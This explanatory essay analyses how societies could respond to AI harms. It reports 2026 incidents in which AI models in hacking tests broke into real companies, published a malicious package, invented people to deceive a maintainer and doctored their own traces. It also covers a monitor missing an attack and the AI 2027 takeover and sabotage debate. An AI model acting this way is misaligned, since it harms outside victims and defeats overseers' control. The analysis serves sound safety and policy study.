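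Counter Terrorism Policing, a network of British police units that works with MI5 and other intelligence agencies, had about 800 investigations open at any one time in 2023. Police made 169 arrests for terrorism-related activity in 2022. The Home Office counts 39 late-stage plots that police and MI5 disrupted between March 2017 and July 2023, though the count alone can't show how many would have succeeded.

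Identifying the adversary is the least secure of these conditions. Terrorists have to live somewhere, get weapons and often talk to other people, any of which can expose them. In 2022/23 the public sent Counter Terrorism Policing more than 13,000 reports, nearly 2,000 of which contained useful intelligence. But for more than a decade, every terrorist attack in Britain has come from individuals or small groups acting without direction from an organized network. These attackers, whom McCallum has called "fiendishly hard to detect and disrupt", have fewer contacts for investigators to follow and may attack soon after deciding to.

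Speed matters as well, because even a well-staffed agency with a known suspect needs time to act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that police need 10 days from the first sign of a plot to make an arrest. If the time plotters need to finish preparing varies in the simplest random way, with an average of *m* days after that first sign, the chance that the police are in time is

e^(−10/m)

When plots take 60 days on average to prepare, the police stop 85 percent of them. If AI cuts the average to 10 days, they stop 37 percent. If it falls to one day, they stop about one plot in 22,000, and they would have to act within four hours to stop 85 percent again. Faster preparation doesn't weaken a hospital's login checks in this way, because they are already in place when an attack starts.

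### A criminal with AI and an agent without a user

These conditions hold much better for a person who uses AI than for a rogue AI agent.

| Condition | Criminal using AI | Rogue AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | Yes, though a suspect abroad may be out of reach | Only over machines, companies and people |
| Identifiable adversary | A person exists but may be well hidden | There may be no one behind the attack |
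| Officers assigned | Yes | Agencies are still working out how to respond |
| Enough time to act | Less than before | Possibly very little |

Fraud is a crime whether or not the fraudster used a language model, and police already investigate it. The main difficulty is finding the person, especially one who has downloaded an open-weight model. The suspect may also live in a country that won't cooperate. For terrorism, the UK addresses this problem under CONTEST through years of work with allies on shared intelligence and joint investigations, which helps only where the other government is willing.

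Police may have more chances to notice a group planning a biological attack than a person who works only at a computer, because even with AI the group has to get materials and equipment and find a way to deliver the weapon. McCallum is most worried that AI could change what terrorists can do with biological weapons, though he said this misuse had not yet happened. According to Constantin, Filippa Lentzos of King's College London said states and well-resourced groups are the more immediate concern, because AI amplifies expertise without removing the need for it.

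A rogue agent weakens every condition. The police can't arrest a program, though they can investigate its developer or seize a server it is running on. But the server may belong to a company that the agent has broken into, in which case the police would be taking equipment from a victim. Seizing the server might not stop the agent either, because, unlike a jailed burglar, it could carry on elsewhere if it had copied itself.

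Investigators would first have to establish whether the intruder was a rogue agent. From inside a victim's network, an agent that no one controls could look the same as one that a criminal sent. The difference determines what to do next, since there is a criminal to find only in the second case. Similar delays already occur with human attackers. McCallum noted in 2022 that when someone previously unknown attacks without claiming responsibility, it takes time even to establish whether the attack was terrorism.

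An AI agent still runs on physical computers, however, which occupy a building, use electricity, and are owned or paid for by somebody. Interdiction can therefore target the computers even when there is no suspect. The staff of a cloud-computing company may then be best placed to act, since they can switch off the machines even though they have no police powers.

The official postures also don't fit a rogue AI agent well. American prevention covers only terrorism, and a rogue agent would have no obvious political aim, so prevention probably wouldn't apply. Protection would apply, because it also covers other man-made disasters, but the cybersecurity capability refers to operations against "malicious actors", and a rogue agent need not be malicious. In Britain, CONTEST covers only terrorism, so none of its strands covers a rogue agent. If the government borrowed its structure anyway, the counterpart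 of Prevent would be training an AI system not to attack anyone. That is the developer's job, and it changes the AI system itself instead of adapting society to it.

Britain began by assigning people to study the danger. In October 2025, The Independent (2025) reported McCallum's view that MI5 needed to examine future risks from autonomous AI systems that might evade human control. A year later, Constantin reports, he announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, with specialists from the National Cyber Security Centre, the National Crime Agency and AISI. Its task is to "separate the bluster from the realities" and give the government a shared assessment. MI5 already has similar centers for terrorism and for threats from other states. These centers can tell officials which dangers deserve attention, but others have to act on the advice.

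The government was still deciding how to do that in October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said that two government agencies were looking at how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The government expected that a major incident could unfold faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are designed to handle, and that responding would take new expertise and capabilities.

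The rest of the announcement is mostly about hardening and reporting. Two pilot projects had used AI to help find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in government systems, and the government plans to extend them. It is also considering legal changes to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human oversight, and ways to identify and report near misses. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said he wanted Britain to be among the hardest countries to attack with AI. These measures are closer to the Protect strand of CONTEST than to the Pursue strand, which makes sense while nobody has worked out how to pursue an AI agent. Officials may not have long to work that out. On the day McCallum announced the new center, OpenAI told members of Parliament that more incidents involving rogue AI might come to light.

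## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents, sorted by each scheme

OpenAI's warning came after a summer in which one disclosure led to several others. On July 21, 2026, the company disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and entered Hugging Face's systems. Two days later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began searching the records of its own tests for similar incidents. By the end of September, Anthropic, Meta, Google and AISI had reported that AI models had attacked, or tried to attack, real organizations or people during cybersecurity tests.

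### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine in a fictional scenario to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". Anthropic switches off the safeguards that would block hacking so it can measure what a model can do. It told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration in exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular, let them reach the internet, and neither company knew.

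Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the first three cases, which came from a review of 141,006 test runs:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. In four separate runs it took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. The model's written reasoning recognized that the company was real, but the attack continued.
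- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's login details to get further into its systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

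In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth case that the company's first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organizations' systems in January after failing to abort its task. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the exercise, so the models only loosely fit the definition of a rogue AI agent. The testers could have ended any run at any moment, and they lost control only in the sense that nobody was watching. But the runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, long enough for the models to reach strangers' computers.

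### AISI's test and the reports from Meta and Google

UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

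In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. But AISI said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, because the outcome depended on people being alert.

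One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found the accounts it had left behind and used them.

In a case resembling Anthropic's, a testing partner's error gave one of Meta's models unintended internet access, and the model hacked another company, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies, as The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Anthropic and AISI published detailed timelines, so readers can follow their cases step by step.

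### Who noticed, and what stopped the agents

| Case | Who noticed | What ended the agent's activity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, January | Anthropic, in August | Anthropic's summary does not say |
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Anthropic, on July 24 | Anthropic's July report does not say |
| Claude Mythos 5, package on PyPI | PyPI's security systems caught the package within about an hour; Anthropic found the run on July 24 | The session timed out |
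| Internal research model | Anthropic, on July 24 | The model stopped by itself |
| AISI's test | AISI's security team, on July 28 | AISI ended the runs within an hour of the alert |

Nobody at Anthropic stopped the PyPI run. PyPI removed the package automatically, but the agent kept going and was preparing another malicious package when its session ran out. The internal research model did stop, but this may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from earlier points, the model usually kept attacking.

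Anthropic took up to about three months to find its first three cases, the earliest of which dated from April, and about seven months to find the fourth. By July 30, it had reached two of the first three victims, and neither had noticed anything. AISI was much faster, since the agents' unsanctioned activity began on July 25 and ended on July 28. But AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and the alert came from general security monitoring, which flagged unusual data leaving a test machine.

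The reports give less detail about repairs. In July, Anthropic was working with the two companies it had reached and still trying to contact the third, and by September it had notified everyone affected. The July report doesn't specify which weaknesses the companies fixed or how long the work took. AISI and GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, removed what the agents had left there and notified the users the agents had contacted.

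Watching the tests would have made a large difference, because the agents were not especially quick. In the PyPI run, the model had decided to upload a malicious package by action 69 of 1,881 but didn't publish one until about action 1,395, so 70 percent of the run fell between the plan and the upload. Even the shortest of Anthropic's runs took about 10 hours. If the actions were evenly spaced, a person watching this run would have had roughly seven hours to end it, while AISI needed one hour to end a run.

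Monitoring with AI is less straightforward. Anthropic tested several automated monitors on the recorded incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behavior reliably. Another kind, which reads a model's written reasoning afterward, would have missed the PyPI case. The reasoning repeatedly described the outside world as a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the incident as having no real victims.

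### Attacks with a person behind them

In the fall of 2026, attacks by people using AI agents became a much larger problem than agents straying outside their tests. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to closed ones. On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, 2026).

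Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose from fewer than 7 to about 52. Many of these breaches probably involved AI, but the figures don't show how many.

In the earlier hospital example, halving each of the number of attacks, their chance of success and the damage from each success cut the expected loss to an eighth. An eightfold rise in the number of attacks would cancel that reduction.

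These attacks require different responses than the test incidents did. AISI could end its runs because the agents were on its own machines, but a victim can't switch off a criminal's computer.

Hardening works in both situations. The National Cyber Security Centre said the attacks it had seen were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Basic precautions would also have helped against Anthropic's models, which got into the first three organizations with simple methods such as exploiting weak passwords. Companies with those weaknesses were exposed to both kinds of intruder, even if they knew of neither.

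### Sorting the responses

To sort the responses to the test incidents, we count an agent's first move against a real outside system or person as the harmful use, and the first unauthorized entry into such a system as the initial harm. The last column gives the closest American mission area and the closest strand of Britain's CONTEST, which applies only by analogy because none of the incidents was terrorism.

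| Response | Stage | Domain | Closest posture (US; UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI ends its runs and isolates the machines | Defense | Cyber | Protection; Pursue |
| The maintainer refuses the malicious code | Defense | Cyber | Protection; Protect |
| PyPI removes the package | Defense, for anyone who had not installed it | Cyber | Protection; Protect |
| Anthropic and AISI notify those affected | Remedy | Cyber | Response; Prepare |
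| Breached companies work on repairs | Remedy, and defense against the next intruder | Cyber | Protection; Protect |
| AISI and GitHub remove what the agents left | Remedy and avoidance | Cyber | Protection; Pursue |
| Anthropic pauses its cyber tests | Avoidance | Cyber | Protection; Pursue |
| Anthropic seals its test environments and monitors them live | Avoidance | Cyber | Protection; Pursue |
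| Anthropic expands training against such behavior | Mostly outside adaptation | None | None; Prevent |
| US and EU regulators look into the incidents | Avoidance, after the harm | None | None; none |

Sorting by domain reveals almost no differences here, because eight of the ten rows are cyber. The maintainer's refusal belongs under cyber defense, even though the agent was trying to deceive a person, because Buterin separates cyber from information defense by whether people can agree on who the attacker is. They would agree in this case, since nobody would take the side of an agent that invents people to vouch for its malicious code.

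The American mission areas are only slightly more useful, since protection appears in seven rows. The British strands are more useful because they separate measures that act on the agent (Pursue) from those that make a target harder to attack (Protect). This could help an official assign the work, since AI companies and testers would do most of the Pursue work and everybody else most of the Protect work.

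The scheme based on stages best shows how the two reports differ. AISI ended its runs before it could find any harm, so its most important response was a defense. Anthropic learned of its incidents weeks or months after the harm, when it could only help the victims and prevent the next case.

Two rows contain both kinds of work. Removing the accounts that the agents left on GitHub cleaned up some of the mess, and it also kept later agents from using those accounts, as they had already shown they would.

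### Switching off a running agent

AISI's most effective response took an hour and is hard to sort because its stage depends on when it happens. If Anthropic had ended the PyPI run just after the first outside systems installed the package, stopping it then would have been too late to defend those systems but in time to protect others. If Anthropic had ended the run at action 69, when the plan was ready but no package existed, the same step would have been avoidance.

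It is also unclear what halting an agent protects. The table lists the halt as "cyber" because the agents attacked through computers, but AISI didn't know whom they would have attacked next. If an agent had been about to disrupt a power grid, halting it would have been a physical defense, even though AISI's staff would have done the same thing.

Within the same hour, AISI also disabled its staff's access to the most capable models. Under the 2024 framework, this is a capability-modifying intervention, while ending the runs is adaptation. The same awkward split separates blocking a criminal's account with an AI company from locking the criminal out of a victim's network.

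Anthropic's live monitor raises a similar problem. When it detects unexpected internet access or an attempt to escape from a test, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In a test, the monitor does automatically what AISI did by hand. If Anthropic used the same software to block its customers' requests, Bernardi and colleagues would call it a filter and count it as capability-modifying.

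The American capability "Interdiction and Disruption" fits best among the homeland-security categories because it covers hazards as well as attackers. It was written with police and border officers in mind, but AISI only needed to be able to switch off its own machines, which required neither a warrant nor a suspect.

Telling an agent to stop is much less reliable than switching it off. Anthropic replayed parts of the PyPI run with a reminder that the model should only touch systems named in its task. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40 percent of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier.

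AISI's replays of its own case were more worrying. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test to the summary of earlier work from which the model was continuing. With more evidence, the model more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but even with 16 additions it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The researchers point out that an instruction in a summary may carry less weight than one from the user, but a warning can't be relied on to stop an agent like this one.

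These results also affect the row on training. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had been misinformed about the internet. If so, sealing the tests would be nearly enough. But in September, Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the results from the PyPI run one at a time, and the copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model had clearly reached that conclusion only three times.

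Better training seems to help, though it is hard to measure how much. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. The still newer Opus 5.5 never attacked in AISI's replays, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspects a test. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would be no safer outside one, so testers still need a way to switch it off.

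### An inquiry that comes after the harm

Regulators and legislators also responded. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to formally investigate both companies, perhaps starting that month. In Congress, Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, said AISI's findings had made it more urgent to pass the bill before the end of the year, according to Forkast.

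An inquiry starts after the harm but doesn't repair it. A subpoena to Anthropic does nothing for the company whose records Opus 4.7 reached. An inquiry is avoidance by the reasoning Bernardi and colleagues apply to penalties, because its most important effect is on what companies do next.

The inquiry deters the company that decides how carefully to seal a test, not the AI model that attacked. Buterin's proposal to hold owners liable when an AI takes over their equipment is similar in this respect.

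The sums could be large enough to matter. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Take an invented company with a turnover of €10 billion, which could be fined up to €300 million. Suppose that sealing and monitoring its tests would cost €5 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a break-in from 10 percent to 2 percent. If every break-in led to the maximum fine, the measures would save the company an average of

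8% × €300 million = €24 million a year

They would still pay for themselves if only about one break-in in five led to that fine. But some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the law, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If the lawyers are right, the expected fine is zero, and the company would need another reason to seal its tests.

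The inquiry doesn't fit well in any of the schemes. It belongs to no single domain, because the same investigation could follow a break-in, a poisoning or a false story about a candidate. The American mission areas cover preparing for and dealing with incidents, and an investigation into whether a company misled its customers does neither. Pursue includes investigations, but this one fits poorly there because it examines the company that ran the test, while the attacker was the company's software.

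Inquiries can also discourage the disclosures that made these incidents public. The victims whom Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed anything, and Anthropic searched its records only because OpenAI had published an account of its own failure. If such a search mainly leads to a subpoena, the next company may decide not to search. Regulators could reduce this risk by punishing concealed break-ins more heavily than reported ones, but only if they could find out about the concealed ones.

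## The AI 2027 dispute: would hardened defenses stop a hostile AI?

When Anthropic's models broke into strangers' computers in 2026, the company found no sign that the models had a goal beyond the exercise. The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) describes a far more dangerous attacker. Three months after it was published, Buterin argued that the kinds of defense he promotes could thwart even this attacker. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several others who think about AI takeover replied to him.

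### How the scenario ends

*AI 2027* has two endings. In the one that kills humanity, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has evidence that its AI, Agent-4, is working against it, but a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of people. Agent-5 gives such good advice that officials hand it increasing control, and by mid-2028 it is far more intelligent than any human. It secretly makes a deal with a rival Chinese AI, and in 2029 a joint successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both, supposedly to keep the peace. By mid-2030, people are in the way of its factories, so Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. It lets them spread unnoticed until almost everyone is infected, then triggers them with a chemical spray and uses drones to kill the survivors.

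### Biology, hacking and persuasion

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) expects slower progress than the scenario describes but accepts its pace for the sake of argument. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve, even though medicine in the same scenario advances fast enough to make cancer and aging curable by 2029. He asks what would happen if the defenders had the new technology too.

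For biological attacks, Buterin multiplies three effects. Cleaner air might cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4. Tests that detect infection within hours might cut it by another factor of 3, because infected people would isolate, and even crude ways of strengthening the immune system might add a factor of 1.5. The product is 18, within Buterin's stated range of 10 to 20. He thinks a reduction of that size would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles.

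The margin is thin because a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune. At the upper end, dividing by 18 leaves each case infecting one other person, so the outbreak wouldn't shrink. In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin had suggested that filtering might halve transmission, or do somewhat better. If filtering only halves transmission, the combined factor is 9, so a person who would have infected 18 others infects two, and the outbreak grows. An attacker could also design something more contagious than measles.

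If the defenses did bring the number below 1, however, Consensus-1's plan would be in trouble. When each case leads to *R* others on average, each person whom the attacker infects directly accounts for this many infections in total:

1 ÷ (1 − R)

At *R* = 0.5, each person infected directly leads to an average of two infections in total, counting their own. Consensus-1 would therefore have to infect 4 billion people directly to reach all 8 billion, and it could hardly do that unnoticed from a dozen cities. Buterin also expects genetic monitoring, like SecureBio's but in real time, to raise the alarm before the attacker triggers anything.

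He argues for deterrence by denial: if an attack would probably fail in part, an AI that already holds a powerful position might not risk it. He doesn't claim that people would win such a war. But in the scenario, Consensus-1 delays its betrayal for an unusually long time to be surer of success. An attacker that patient might respond to good defenses by waiting and quietly weakening them.

Buterin says these defenses also depend on three conditions outside biology: Consensus-1 must not control all the local authorities in charge of physical security, be able to hack their defenses, or have persuaded people that they don't need to defend themselves.

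He acknowledges that he is more optimistic about defending against hacking than most security experts. He argues that if excellent flaw-finding AI is openly available, developers will run it on their own code before release, and attackers who run it afterward will find nothing. He expects flaws to survive in unimportant software and in programs whose intended behavior is hard to specify, but not in the systems that keep people alive. His evidence is a decline in flaws per thousand lines of code, but it is weak because he took it from a survey compiled by an AI research tool.

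His better argument starts from the scenario's assumption that there will be enormous numbers of superintelligent AI copies thinking thousands of times faster than people. If these copies can't write secure code, superintelligence is much weaker than the scenario assumes, and if they can, secure code is possible. This seems right, but it doesn't establish that the copies would write secure code for us.

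Persuasion is harder to defend against. In the 2024 interview, Rob Wiblin pointed out that programmers can fix a software flaw almost as soon as they find it, but nobody can rewrite a human being. In both 2024 and 2025, Buterin proposed giving each person an AI that runs on their own device, acts in their interest and checks what they see for attempts to influence them. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese phone app that checks links and rumors. If there isn't time to equip everyone, he would start with politicians, civil servants and programmers, since they make the decisions that matter most.

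This would help against lies and manipulative messages, but the scenario in *AI 2027* doesn't depend on them. *AI 2027* says its story would work even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. Agent-5 wins trust mainly by being useful, and a loyal assistant that checked its advice would usually find it good.

### The policies Buterin draws from this

If defense is possible, Buterin argues, people can adjust how much power the leading AI has over everyone else. He still wants to slow down superintelligence, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware. Secure chips would help here too, by letting inspectors check that countries are complying. He also supports making AI systems safer and requiring AI companies to be more transparent.

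Buterin disagrees with many AI safety advocates about openness. They often oppose open-weight models because they want a careful company to reach superintelligence before anyone dangerous does. Buterin thinks defense becomes unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead, so he wants capabilities to spread enough to maintain a balance of power. He also rejects the idea that American companies must race to beat China, because if the winner's AI turned out to be hostile, nobody would be left to resist it.

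Finally, he prefers defenses that "armor the sheep" to ones that "hunt down all the wolves". Stopping every possible attacker would require a dominant power that watches everyone, and a hostile AI could take over the surveillance system and use it to attack.

### Who would build the defenses?

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees with much of this, including the point about open models. He also admits that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one he described. His main objection is that nobody trustworthy would be left to build the defenses by 2030. In his view, the leading companies would have bought, joined or crushed their competitors. Hostile AIs would have developed nearly all of the new medicines, and the loyal assistant wouldn't exist because in this ending nobody learns in time how to make an advanced AI loyal to anyone.

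Abram Demski drew the same conclusion about defensive technology in general. If the best AIs were allies and a defense stood in their way, they could simply fail to produce it or produce a poor version.

Tom Davidson suggested a test for whether the AI is sabotaging defensive work. OpenBrain could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had a great idea that the AI should have found but didn't, this would be evidence of sabotage, and the company could train the AI to stop holding back.

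Kokotajlo replied by comparing a hostile AI to OpenAI. Many people worry that OpenAI could gain too much power, and outside experts could list ten reforms that would prevent this. OpenAI probably isn't carrying out any of them, yet few people treat this as proof of bad intentions, because they disagree about which reforms are obviously necessary. He argued that an AI could likewise fund many impressive defensive projects and neglect only the ones that would stop it.

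Lukas Finnveden thought the comparison underestimated OpenBrain's staff, who have far more power over their AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo conceded that the situation would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI and insisted on defenses. He had imagined that the leaders trusted it and a few employees were worried. So the sabotage argument depends partly on how suspicious the staff are of their AI, which can change. Staff who had read about the 2026 break-ins might well be more suspicious than those at the fictional OpenBrain.

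### How many AIs, how much time and how fast?

Both sides' conclusions follow fairly well from their assumptions, which differ on three points.

| | Buterin needs | Kokotajlo and his allies need |
|---|---|---|
| Independent AI systems | At least one AI near the leader's level that works for the defenders | The strongest AIs are all hostile and cooperate with each other |
| Time | Years in which to prepare, and rivals close behind the leader | A lead of a few months that decides the outcome |
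| Speed of deployment | Filters and secure software spread as fast as the attacker's factories | People install too little, too late, or let the attacker choose what to install |

Having several companies doesn't guarantee several independent AIs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three companies has a 50 percent chance of making a trustworthy AI. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

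1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 percent

If they all succeed or fail together, it is only 50 percent. Demski suspects the truth is closer to the second case, even with hundreds of companies, because they would use similar methods and data.

Hostile AIs could also join forces, as in *AI 2027*. Davidson asked why they would ally with each other and not with people, since any one of them could gain by exposing the rest. Finnveden liked the idea of offering AIs deals to do so but doubted that people would offer enough. Thane Ruthenis doubted that a deal could mean anything, because people couldn't enforce it once a superintelligence no longer needed them.

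Buterin says his arguments get stronger the longer such AI takes to arrive. In July 2025, he noted that the length of tasks AI can complete alone was doubling about every seven months, which would bring it to the length of a whole human career in the mid-2030s. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), from the AI evaluation organization METR, has since reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and tasks of up to 27 hours. Getting from 27 hours to an 80,000-hour career takes about 11.5 doublings, so at the new pace AI would get there in roughly three and a half years, in the spring of 2030. This is a crude extrapolation from mostly software tasks, but by Buterin's own standard it weakens his case.

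Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagree about how large a lead a hostile AI would need. Kokotajlo thinks a trustworthy AI six months behind a hostile one would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to take longer than that. Davidson thinks a six-month lag would be fine, because building new infrastructure and an AI takeover would both take years.

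The two sides may be thinking of different kinds of work. In *AI 2027*, the Agent-5 copies do a century's worth of thinking in six months, so a lead of that length could be overwhelming in a search for software flaws. It would matter much less for air filters, which someone has to manufacture and install. The leading open-weight models of 2026 were about two to seven months behind closed ones, which is roughly the range in dispute. Nobody knows whether such gaps would persist once AI did most of the research.

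Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors and filters in our buildings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, doubts that people would prepare in time. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions before chatbots began encouraging them. The record on air quality supports Yudkowsky's doubt. Buterin complained in 2024 that governments had neglected indoor air even after Covid, even though he thought at most $5 billion of public money would pay for many of the missing defenses.

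Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, up to about 2035, and predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who builds the defenses and when. Foresight Institute, a nonprofit, has published a d/acc scenario for 2035 with input from Buterin, but offers it as a starting point for criticism, not as a prediction.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from Kokotajlo's own AI Futures Project, explores a world with more competition. OpenBrain's American rivals are only one month behind, and one of them makes an AI that is on humanity's side. Two hostile AIs estimate their chance of taking over at only 10 percent, so they bargain instead. People survive but give up three-quarters of outer space. This fictional scenario doesn't prove what would happen, but it suggests that Kokotajlo's team also considers the number of independent AIs very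 important. Kokotajlo found the scenario a bit too optimistic, though he said similar things often happen in his team's role-playing exercises.

### Can strength in one domain make up for weakness in another?

Buterin's reply considers biological, cyber and information defense separately and leaves open whether they would be enough together. Wiblin had raised this problem with him in 2024, citing the computer scientist Wei Dai. Dai argued that advanced AI would speed up research in every direction, and that even one direction favoring attack could be enough to cause human extinction.

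Buterin answered that domains where defense is strong can compensate for domains where it is weak. He noted that cannons made castles useless, yet physical warfare as a whole doesn't clearly favor attack more than it did a thousand years ago. But this example shows, at most, that defenders can recover within a single domain over several centuries. It doesn't explain how secure software would protect people from an airborne virus.

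Suppose a hostile AI has a 1 percent chance of success by hacking, 1 percent by persuasion and 40 percent by biology. The overall danger depends on how it can attack:

| The attacker | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a domain at random | (1% + 1% + 40%) ÷ 3 | 14% |
| Picks the weakest domain | The highest of the three | 40% |
| Tries all three, with independent results | 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.6 | About 41% |
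| Has to hack or persuade its way into a laboratory before a biological attack | (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) × 40% | About 0.8% |

The average of 14 percent is a reasonable measure for criminals who are divided equally among the three domains, each skilled in only one and unable to switch quickly. It badly understates the danger from an AI that is good at everything, because the AI can switch to whatever works best. AI Futures Project also concludes that a hostile AI can concentrate on any critical domain where attack has the advantage.

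This affects how to spend money. Halving the risks from hacking and persuasion would leave the versatile attacker's chance at 40 percent, while halving the biological risk would cut it to 20 percent. Sorting defenses by domain therefore helps a government find the weakest one, but is misleading if the government judges its overall safety by adding up the scores.

Buterin is right in the case shown in the last row, where the AI can reach a laboratory only by hacking or persuading someone. Strong cyber and information defenses then make up for weak biological ones. He told Wiblin that fixing cybersecurity would rule out every disaster in which the AI has to hack something. This works only if every route to the laboratory passes through a strong defense. In *AI 2027*, governments have already given the AI its own factories, weapons and robots, so it wouldn't need to break in anywhere, and its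 chance would return to 40 percent.

Kokotajlo argued that even if France's power grid and networks could withstand superintelligent hacking, the country would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones from the world's two largest economies.

The table also depends on a complete list of routes. Demski thinks a superintelligence would find a better route than any that people can foresee. Viliam, another commenter, said the AI could get around Buterin's defenses by designing a virus and a filter that stops every other virus, making people who prepare for disasters look ridiculous, and attacking in several ways at once.

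The argument that a hostile AI could always find a cleverer attack has limited force, because it can be made against any defense. It is still a reason to prefer defenses that work against many kinds of attack, and to have people check equipment that an AI designed.

### Wei Dai's doubts about d/acc

Wei Dai goes further in his full response to Buterin's 2023 essay. He worries that AI may inherently work against decentralization and democracy, as well as against defense in at least one area, and that people pushing the other way may not be strong enough to counter it.

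He is referring to persuasion. Training an AI to manipulate someone is straightforward, because the trainer can measure whether the person complied. Training one to protect people from manipulation is much harder, because the trainer must first specify which changes of mind are good. Buterin's loyal assistant would face this problem every time its owner encountered a new argument.

Large organizations usually become clumsy as they grow, which leaves room for small ones. Copies of the same AI could coordinate much more easily than human employees, so a single AI could profitably run a far larger part of the economy, making it less decentralized. Whoever controlled that AI would presumably have less need to listen to voters.

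He also expects AI to advance science and technology faster than philosophy and wisdom, because chemistry experiments give clear results that an AI can learn from and ethical questions don't. Society might then gain new powers faster than it learns how to use them.

A d/acc defense may still be worth building even if the trend is against it. But the trend is a reason not to rely on the market to spread AI's power widely. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) argues that developers have to build this distribution of power into AI from the start, because centralized means may never lead to a decentralized future.

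### Armor for everyone, or control of the strongest?

Kokotajlo said that the preference for armoring sheep over hunting wolves might be the only policy on Buterin's list that he disagreed with. He would also choose armor where it is feasible, but he argued that we deal with murder by catching murderers because we can't make everybody impossible to kill. For superintelligence, he thinks the best strategy is to make sure the most powerful AIs at any given time are trustworthy, though it may be tolerable if weaker ones are not.

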